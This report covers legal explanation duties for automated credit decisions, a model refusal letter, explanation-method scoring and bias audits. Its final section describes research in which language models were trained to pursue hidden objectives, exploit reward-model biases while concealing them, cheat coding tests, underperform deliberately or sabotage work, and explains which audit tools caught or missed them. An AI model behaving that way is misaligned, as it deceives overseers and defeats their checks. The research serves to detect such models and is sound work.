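| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Stage that supplies the content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: suitable data, checked for bias | Provider, under the supervision of authorities | Pre-modelling: profiles by group, label checks | 2 December 2027 |
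| AI Act, Article 11: technical documentation | Provider to authorities | All three: datasheets, design choices, global explanations | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: instructions and oversight | Provider to deployer | Explainable modelling, or post-modelling for a black box | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: role of the system and main elements of the decision | Deployer to affected person | Explainable modelling or post-modelling: one decision | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described above |
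| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): logic of an automated decision | Organisation that makes the decision or decisive score, to the person | Explainable modelling or post-modelling: one decision | May 2018 |
| Credit directive, Article 18(8): explanation of the assessment | Lender to consumer | Explainable modelling or post-modelling: one decision | 20 November 2026 |
| US law: specific principal reasons | Lender to applicant | Explainable modelling or post-modelling: one decision | Already in force |
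| Quebec law: reasons, factors and parameters | Business to the person | Explainable modelling or post-modelling: one decision | September 2023 |

No law in the table requires an interpretable model. A lender may use a black-box model if it can still explain each decision accurately, but it then has to show that its separate explanation method is faithful to the model.

A lender that buys a model should settle these questions in the contract. Article 13 will eventually require the provider to supply instructions, but the lender already owes its applicants explanations. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply explanation cards under Article 13, which deployers could use to prepare explanations for affected people.

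### A letter to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender's software made the decision alone and a high income starts at 40,000 a year. The lender could write the following letter, in which the numbers are only for reference.

1. We have refused your loan application.
2. A computer program made the decision, and none of our staff reviewed it.
3. The program used three facts from your application form: your income is below 40,000 a year, you have no savings and you have a loan to repay.
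4. It turned these facts into a score and approves applications that score 60 or more. Yours scored 10.
5. We refused your application because your income is below 40,000 and you have no savings.
6. You would have received the loan with an income of at least 40,000 and savings, but either one alone would not have been enough.
7. Your existing loan lowered your score by 10 points but made no difference to the decision.
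8. We look for both a high income and savings because customers who had both missed fewer payments in our past records.
9. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us, and we will correct it and decide again.
10. You can also ask a member of our staff to explain the decision, give them your view and request a review.
11. We may change the program, so we cannot promise that the same rules will apply if you apply again.

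| Sentence | Duties it serves | What the lender should check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Notice of the refusal; role of the system | That nobody reviewed the case |
| 3 | GDPR: which personal data the lender used | That the list is complete and matches the form |
| 4 | GDPR and credit directive: the procedure and its effect on the decision | The score and the threshold on that date |
| 5 | US law and Quebec law: specific reasons; Article 86: main elements | That both reasons really affected the decision |
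| 6 | GDPR: how different data would have changed the result | The model's output for each change |
| 7 | GDPR: how the lender used each fact | The model's output without the existing loan |
| 8 | Credit directive: relevance of the information | Evidence from the lender's records |
| 9 and 10 | Correction, human review and the right to contest | That staff have the authority to change the decision |
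| 11 | None directly, but prevents a misunderstanding | Planned changes to the model |

Sentence 4 alone would not be enough in the United States, because it tells the applicant only that the score was too low. Sentence 5 gives the specific reasons. A US version would also need a standard notice about discrimination and the name of the agency that supervises the lender.

A US lender could leave out the existing loan mentioned in sentence 7, since it was not a principal reason for the refusal. Under the Dun & Bradstreet standard, however, the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the lender used and how, and the program did use the loan information. Mentioning the loan without qualification would mislead the applicant, so the sentence also states that it did not affect the decision.

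Sentences 3 and 9 let the applicant correct errors in the data, such as a blank savings field stored as "no savings". Explaining the calculation accurately would not be enough, because the program applied its formula correctly to a false entry.

Sentence 8 is the hardest to support because the lender's recent records can't show how people it now refuses would have repaid. The lender needs older records from when it lent more widely, or evidence from other lenders. If it has neither, it must leave the sentence out and should reconsider the rule.

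The letter also keeps part of the formula secret. An applicant can work out from sentences 4 and 7 that the score starts at 20 and that an existing loan lowers it by 10 points, but not how many points income and savings add. If the lender considers even this too revealing, it can't simply delete the sentences. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it would have to submit the disputed information to the authority or a court.

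### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

With a black box, the lender has to choose a technical method to produce sentences 5 to 7. Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods suit which article of the AI Act. A legal expert translated each article into properties that an explanation should have, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The researchers then rated ten methods for each property on a scale from 1 to 5. A method's score for one group of properties is

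group score = Σ λₛ · rₛ / Σ λₛ

where rₛ is the rating for property s divided by 5. The weight λₛ is 1 if the article requires the property, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the requirement is partial. The overall score is the average of the groups. Methods that explain only the whole model drop out for Article 86, which concerns single decisions. Methods that explain only single decisions drop out for the technical documentation under Article 11.

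For Article 86, the researchers require an explanation to name every feature that influenced the output and no others. It should also be stable, short and reasonably resistant to manipulation. Their ratings and formula give these results for five of the methods.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors, which finds short if-then rules for one case | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
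| RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, scoring 0.84, and for Article 11, scoring 0.76. RuleSHAP and partial dependence plots follow in both cases. The rankings did not change when the researchers raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

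That test leaves out the ratings, which are the least certain part of the calculation. DiCE loses points mainly because of its low stability rating. But a lender with only eight kinds of applicant can try every change and will always get the same answer. It can also calculate SHAP values exactly. If both methods get 5 for stability, they tie at 0.84. The ranking therefore depends on how a lender implements the methods. The researchers also warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance.

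The list of properties also leaves out whether an explanation tells applicants what would have changed the decision, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice mentioned. Even faithful SHAP values can leave the refused applicant thinking that a high income alone would be enough. Sovrano and colleagues partly address this by suggesting counterfactuals and simple rules for presenting the results to people who need a short explanation. They did not score interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so the comparison can't show whether a scorecard would serve a lender better than any of the ten methods.

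### Explanation or justification

Górski argues, more fundamentally, that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the rules but the consumer gains nothing useful. Developers designed the explanation methods to improve their models. A consumer who learns that age contributed 40% to a rejection still does not know whether the lender was allowed to use age, or how to challenge the decision.

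Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A court that relies on an expert also can't simply write that the expert decided. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. Its letter should give the consumer the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning they can challenge.

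Existing guidance supports part of this. Górski cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities. Under these guidelines, organisations should explain which categories of data they used, why these are relevant, how they built the profile and how they used it in the decision. Explaining why the data are relevant requires a justification, which no attribution method can supply. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automated processing. In 2023 it fined a bank €300,000 after the bank automatically rejected a credit card application and gave the customer only general information about its scoring.

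Górski's evidence that people can't use technical explanations is too weak for the conclusion he draws from it. He cites studies in which lawyers saw passages of text with the words that LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM had marked as important. The lawyers were unsure what to make of them, and tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they normally worked with. Sentence 6 of the letter also comes from a technical method, but these studies tested raw output on specialists, so they don't show that a borrower would fail to understand it.

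The comparison with judges is also limited. A judge's written reasons may differ from what really led to the verdict, and the law accepts this partly because nobody can inspect the judge's mind and a higher court can re-examine the case. A lender can rerun its model with different inputs, so the law need not accept a respectable reason in place of the real one. If the lender justified the refusal by pointing to the existing loan, it might produce a coherent argument about debt and affordability. That argument would fit Górski's description of a justification in form, but it would not describe the procedure actually applied, as the Court requires, or give the real reasons, as US law requires.

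The two standards therefore work best in order. The lender first needs a faithful explanation showing that income and savings were the reasons for the refusal. It can then justify refusing the loan to someone without a high income and savings. Górski accepts technical methods as a source for such letters but objects to sending their results to consumers without further work.

He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit mistakes. This would save staff time, but in Arunkumar V's tests such explanations often left out something the person had to change. A lender that automates its letters should have software check every reason and suggested change in a letter against the scoring model before sending it.

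## Using explanations to audit a model and detect bias

A lender can send every refused applicant an accurate letter and still treat one group worse than another, because each letter describes a single case. An audit looks at the decisions together and compares them with a standard that the auditor chose in advance. It has five steps:

1. State the claim to test.
2. Get access to the system.
3. Measure the outcomes for each group.
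4. Use explanations to look for the cause of any difference.
5. Change the suspected cause and measure again.

### Stating a claim that evidence can refute

Benchekroun and colleagues define auditability as being able to make sure that a model behaves as expected. They expect an auditor to ask, among other things, whether the model includes unintended biases. That question is too broad to test until it is turned into a claim that specifies the groups, the outcome, the people covered and how large a difference would matter. The lender's claim could be that, among applicants with a high income and no existing loan, group B's approval rate is at least 0.8 times group A's. The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment practice, where a lower ratio is a warning sign of discrimination.

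Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a lender meets the standard, and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject it. The presumption determines who has the burden of proof. Unclear data favour the lender if the auditor presumes compliance, whereas a lender presumed to be in violation has to produce the evidence that clears it.

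Small audits often give inconclusive results. Suppose applicants in two groups have the same chance of approval, about one half. With 50 applicants in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points or more would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, the probability of such a gap is below one in a billion. A small audit that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists.

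Who does the audit also matters. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties such as regulators and journalists. Internal auditors usually have the most access, while third parties have the least reason to please the organisation. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent auditor to test them for bias every year.

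### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. The last column of the table applies the paper's categories to the loan model.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it allows | What it reveals about the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test cases, counterfactuals, LIME and Shapley values | All eight decisions |
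| Internals | Parameters, activations and gradients, and permission to train the model further | Integrated gradients, study of internal features, stronger searches for failures | The formula and the threshold |
| Data and documents | Training data, code, design records and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design choice | The original forms and the program that stores blanks |

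Queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that none does. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. If a filter screens the model's outputs, an auditor who sees only the final result can't study the model and the filter separately.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only send queries can collect conversations in which it does not. An auditor with access to the internals can also train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If this proves impossible, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to that information. This is better evidence than a collection of harmless conversations, but a different classifier might still succeed where the auditor's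 failed.

Cen and Alur are more positive about queries, which they consider the minimum for any meaningful audit. With queries, the evidence comes directly from the system, the same test works on different algorithms, and the developer does not have to disclose trade secrets. They think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. But they accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

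In the loan example, the lender's software stores blank savings fields as "no savings" before the data reach the model. An auditor needs the original forms to find this fault, because no number of queries to the model would reveal it.

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the parameters, or having them work on site under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need this to interpret the results.

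### Measuring outcomes by group

Suppose the auditor obtains records on 1,000 applicants from each group, all with a high income and no existing loan. The formula gives them 90 points if the record shows savings and 50 if it does not, so each outcome depends only on the savings field. In each group, 600 people have savings, but the records show savings for only 570 in group A and 420 in group B.

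| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who get a loan | 57% | 42% |
| Share of people with real savings who get a loan | 95% | 70% |
| Share of approved applicants who really have savings | 100% | 100% |

Group B's approval rate divided by group A's is 42/57, or 0.74. This is below 0.8, so the claim fails. At this point the auditor can calculate only the first row, because the other two require the applicants' true savings.

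The three rows correspond to common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among qualified people in each group, and predictive parity requires that approved applicants in each group are equally likely to be qualified. Here real savings stand in for being qualified. Repayment would be a better measure, but the lender does not know whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could truthfully report that its model satisfies predictive parity, so an auditor should choose the measures before seeing the results.

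A model often can't satisfy all these definitions at once. Suppose the records were perfect, but 60% of group A and 40% of group B had savings. The last two rows would be 100% for both groups, but the ratio of approval rates would be 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to investigate whether the difference comes from an error, real differences in wealth or a rule that the lender cannot justify.

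### Finding the cause and confirming it

Group membership is not an input to the formula, so its marginal Shapley value is zero for every applicant, and changing an applicant's group in the lender's files would not change the score. An auditor could correctly report that the model does not use group membership, but would be wrong to conclude from this that the groups have equal chances.

Researchers also make this mistake. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, found articles that treat a low importance for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. They explain that low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. It isn't sufficient because other features may carry the same information, as recorded savings do here. And if the groups really differ in savings, a lender may have to use group membership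 to make their approval rates equal, so parity can require the attribute to have more importance.

Attributions are more useful when the auditor averages them within each group. Relative to the average applicant's score of 69.8 in the audit, savings add an average of 3 points in group A and subtract an average of 3 in group B. Income and existing loans contribute nothing, because both are the same for all these applicants. The 6-point gap between the groups' average scores therefore comes entirely from savings, so the auditor knows to examine that field.

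Conditional Shapley values would also give group membership a small share, −1.5 points for a refused applicant in group B and +1.5 for one in group A. This shows that savings and group are correlated in the records, but not why.

The explanation for each refusal is "no savings". This is faithful to the model, which would have approved the same application with savings recorded. But it is false for 180 of the 580 refused applicants in group B and 30 of the 430 in group A, who did have savings. The auditor can trace this error only through the original forms, where 300 people in group B and 50 in group A left the savings field blank.

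To confirm the cause, the auditor can first run the model only on applicants who filled in the field. It approves 570 of 950 in group A and 420 of 700 in group B, or 60% of each. This suggests that the blanks are the cause, but applicants who filled in the field might differ from those who didn't. The auditor should ask those who left it blank about their savings, enter the answers and run the model again. It then approves 600 people in each group, and the ratio is 1.

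The change has to target the suspected cause. If the lender lowered its threshold to 50, the model would approve everyone in the audit and the ratio would also rise to 1, but the false records would remain.

### How well explanations detect bias

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about how explainable AI helps fairness. They found that the claims were often vague, rested on unstated moral assumptions or went beyond what the methods can do. Some authors they cite argue that auditors don't need explanations at all. This is reasonable if the auditor only wants to know whether approval rates differ, since a list of decisions is enough to calculate the ratio of 0.74. Explanations become useful when the auditor looks for the cause of the difference.

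Investigators have found problems both by comparing a model's outputs with other data and by reading explanations of the model. The Obermeyer study found bias by comparing patients' illnesses with their risk scores. An explanation of the algorithm would have shown that it did not use race and that it based its predictions on earlier insurance claims, neither of which looks suspicious. In the pneumonia case, accuracy on test data could not expose the asthma pattern, but doctors recognised the rule as dangerous when they read it.

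*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes how researchers used LIME on several models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. The models relied largely on static variables, which in this field are usually facts that a person can't change, such as their past record. The survey credits the explanations with revealing the bias. They showed what the models relied on, but we would need to compare outcomes by group to know whether this put any group at a disadvantage.

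Researchers can test detection more directly by planting a bias and asking an auditor to find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models to take three kinds of shortcut on medical questions: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. To check that each bias was present, they compared the models' answers to questions with and without the relevant patient characteristic. An AI investigator then tried to find the biases.

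The investigator's success varied with how well a model had kept its general abilities and natural style during the training that planted the bias. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in older test models. One model, trained to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car, gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. The researchers also tested the logit lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, on a different set of 19 models. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. A tool may fail in such an experiment because the test model is damaged, so the results may not carry over to a model in normal use.

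Asking people whether a system seems fair is a poor substitute for these tests. One study that Deck and colleagues cite found that explanations helped people judge whether an algorithm matched their own ideas of fairness. But other work they cite suggests that people who get a favourable decision may find it fair with almost any explanation. Perceived fairness also fell when explanations helped people see that outcomes were biased. A good explanation of an unfair system should have this effect, so a lender that chose its letters by how fair they seemed might reject the most informative one.

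People can still contribute what they know about their own cases. The 180 people in group B with unrecorded savings would recognise their letters as wrong. None of them could see that this happened six times as often in their group, but the lender could find out by counting the corrections from each group.

### Whether explanations are equally good for all groups

An explanation method can match the model well for one group and badly for another. Deck and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 that treat such differences as a form of unfairness in their own right. An auditor should therefore report faithfulness separately for each group.

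Even this would miss the problem in the loan example, where the explanation "no savings" matches the model's behaviour for every refused applicant but is false far more often in group B. Group B therefore also gets bad advice more often, because the explanation suggests that people whose savings are missing from the records should start saving, when they only need to correct the form.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a formal standard for a different problem, in which a model reaches equal outcomes by unequal reasoning:

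P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel contains the features relevant to the task, and A is the protected attribute, with a and b as two groups. People with the same relevant features should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group.

Suppose the lender kept its formula for group A but used the following one for group B:

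score = 20 + 30·I + 30·S + 20·I·S − 20·D

The two formulas make the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so approval rates would not reveal the difference. An applicant with a high income, savings and an existing loan scores 80 under both, but the loan lowers the score by 10 points in group A and by 20 in group B. If the lender raised its threshold to 95, the difference would affect decisions, because applicants with a high income, savings and no loan score 90 in group A and 100 in group B.

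Applying the same reasoning to every group may not always be fair because, as Deck and colleagues point out, the same feature can mean different things in different groups. For example, the language of hate speech varies with its target, and a detector that accounts for this can be more accurate and fairer. A lender that used separate formulas for different groups would still have to show that the difference reflected something real about repayment and that the law allowed it.

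Equal explanations also don't guarantee equal understanding. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the term epistemic fairness to mean that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and finds that no existing metric measures it. To check for it, a lender would have to test its explanation letters on people from each group, including those reading in a second language.

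### Who should produce the explanations

A dishonest provider can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look innocent. Auditors should produce their own explanations and treat the provider's as claims to check. They should choose the test cases without telling the provider in advance, and confirm that the model they are testing is the one that makes the real decisions. They should also use records of those decisions to measure outcomes, such as how many people got a loan, which explanations can't change.

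Deck and colleagues note that developers who produce fairness reports decide what less powerful people get to see. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would help applicants, but the cards also come from the provider, so an auditor should recalculate a sample of them even when the provider is honest.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and argues that methods applied after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The claim is convincing for an auditor who has only explanations. But an auditor who has the full loan formula can see that it does not use group membership, and the audit of the savings field did not depend on trusting any explanation.

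### Looking for a hidden objective in a language model

Auditors of language models often don't know what kind of fault to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, tested whether they could find one anyway. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Depending on their access, they could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

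*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these data failed. Because only one team lacked the data, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. But the result fits the loan example, where the data contained evidence that was missing from the model's behaviour.

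People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again important. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

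Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a wider range of cases. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

| Tool | Success rate |
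|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

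The best tools work from outputs alone, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. However, an ordinary chat service does not usually let customers have the model continue raw text or write the user's message, so an outside auditor may need the developer's help even for these tests. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained more strongly not to confess, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which queries were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

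An investigator can get the right evidence from a tool and still not reach the right conclusion. For models that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code, sparse autoencoders found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator still asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. When honesty steering led models to claim faults they did not have, the investigator followed these false leads.

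In a later test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these did not show up in the averages. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the test shows little about models that conceal their aims.

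Outsiders who can only query a model can still compare it with its competitors. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses statistical tests to check whether one provider's model behaves differently from others on a topic the auditor chooses. The result depends on the comparison models, and the method can confirm a suspected bias but can't find biases the auditor didn't already suspect.

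Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when the parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced this to one run in 30, which confirmed that the names had caused most of the errors.

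The researchers then asked another AI system to predict which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictions, though all three had helped in earlier exercises with planted behaviours. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. An auditor who can run the edited prompt does not need to predict its effect, and a complete investigation cost only about $1 to $2.

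A lender that uses a language model to assess applicants' letters could run each letter 30 times with the original name and 30 times with a name more common in another ethnic group. A change in the approval rate would show that the name affects decisions. If the rate stayed the same, the lender would still have to compare real outcomes by group, because the model could be responding to an address or writing style instead.
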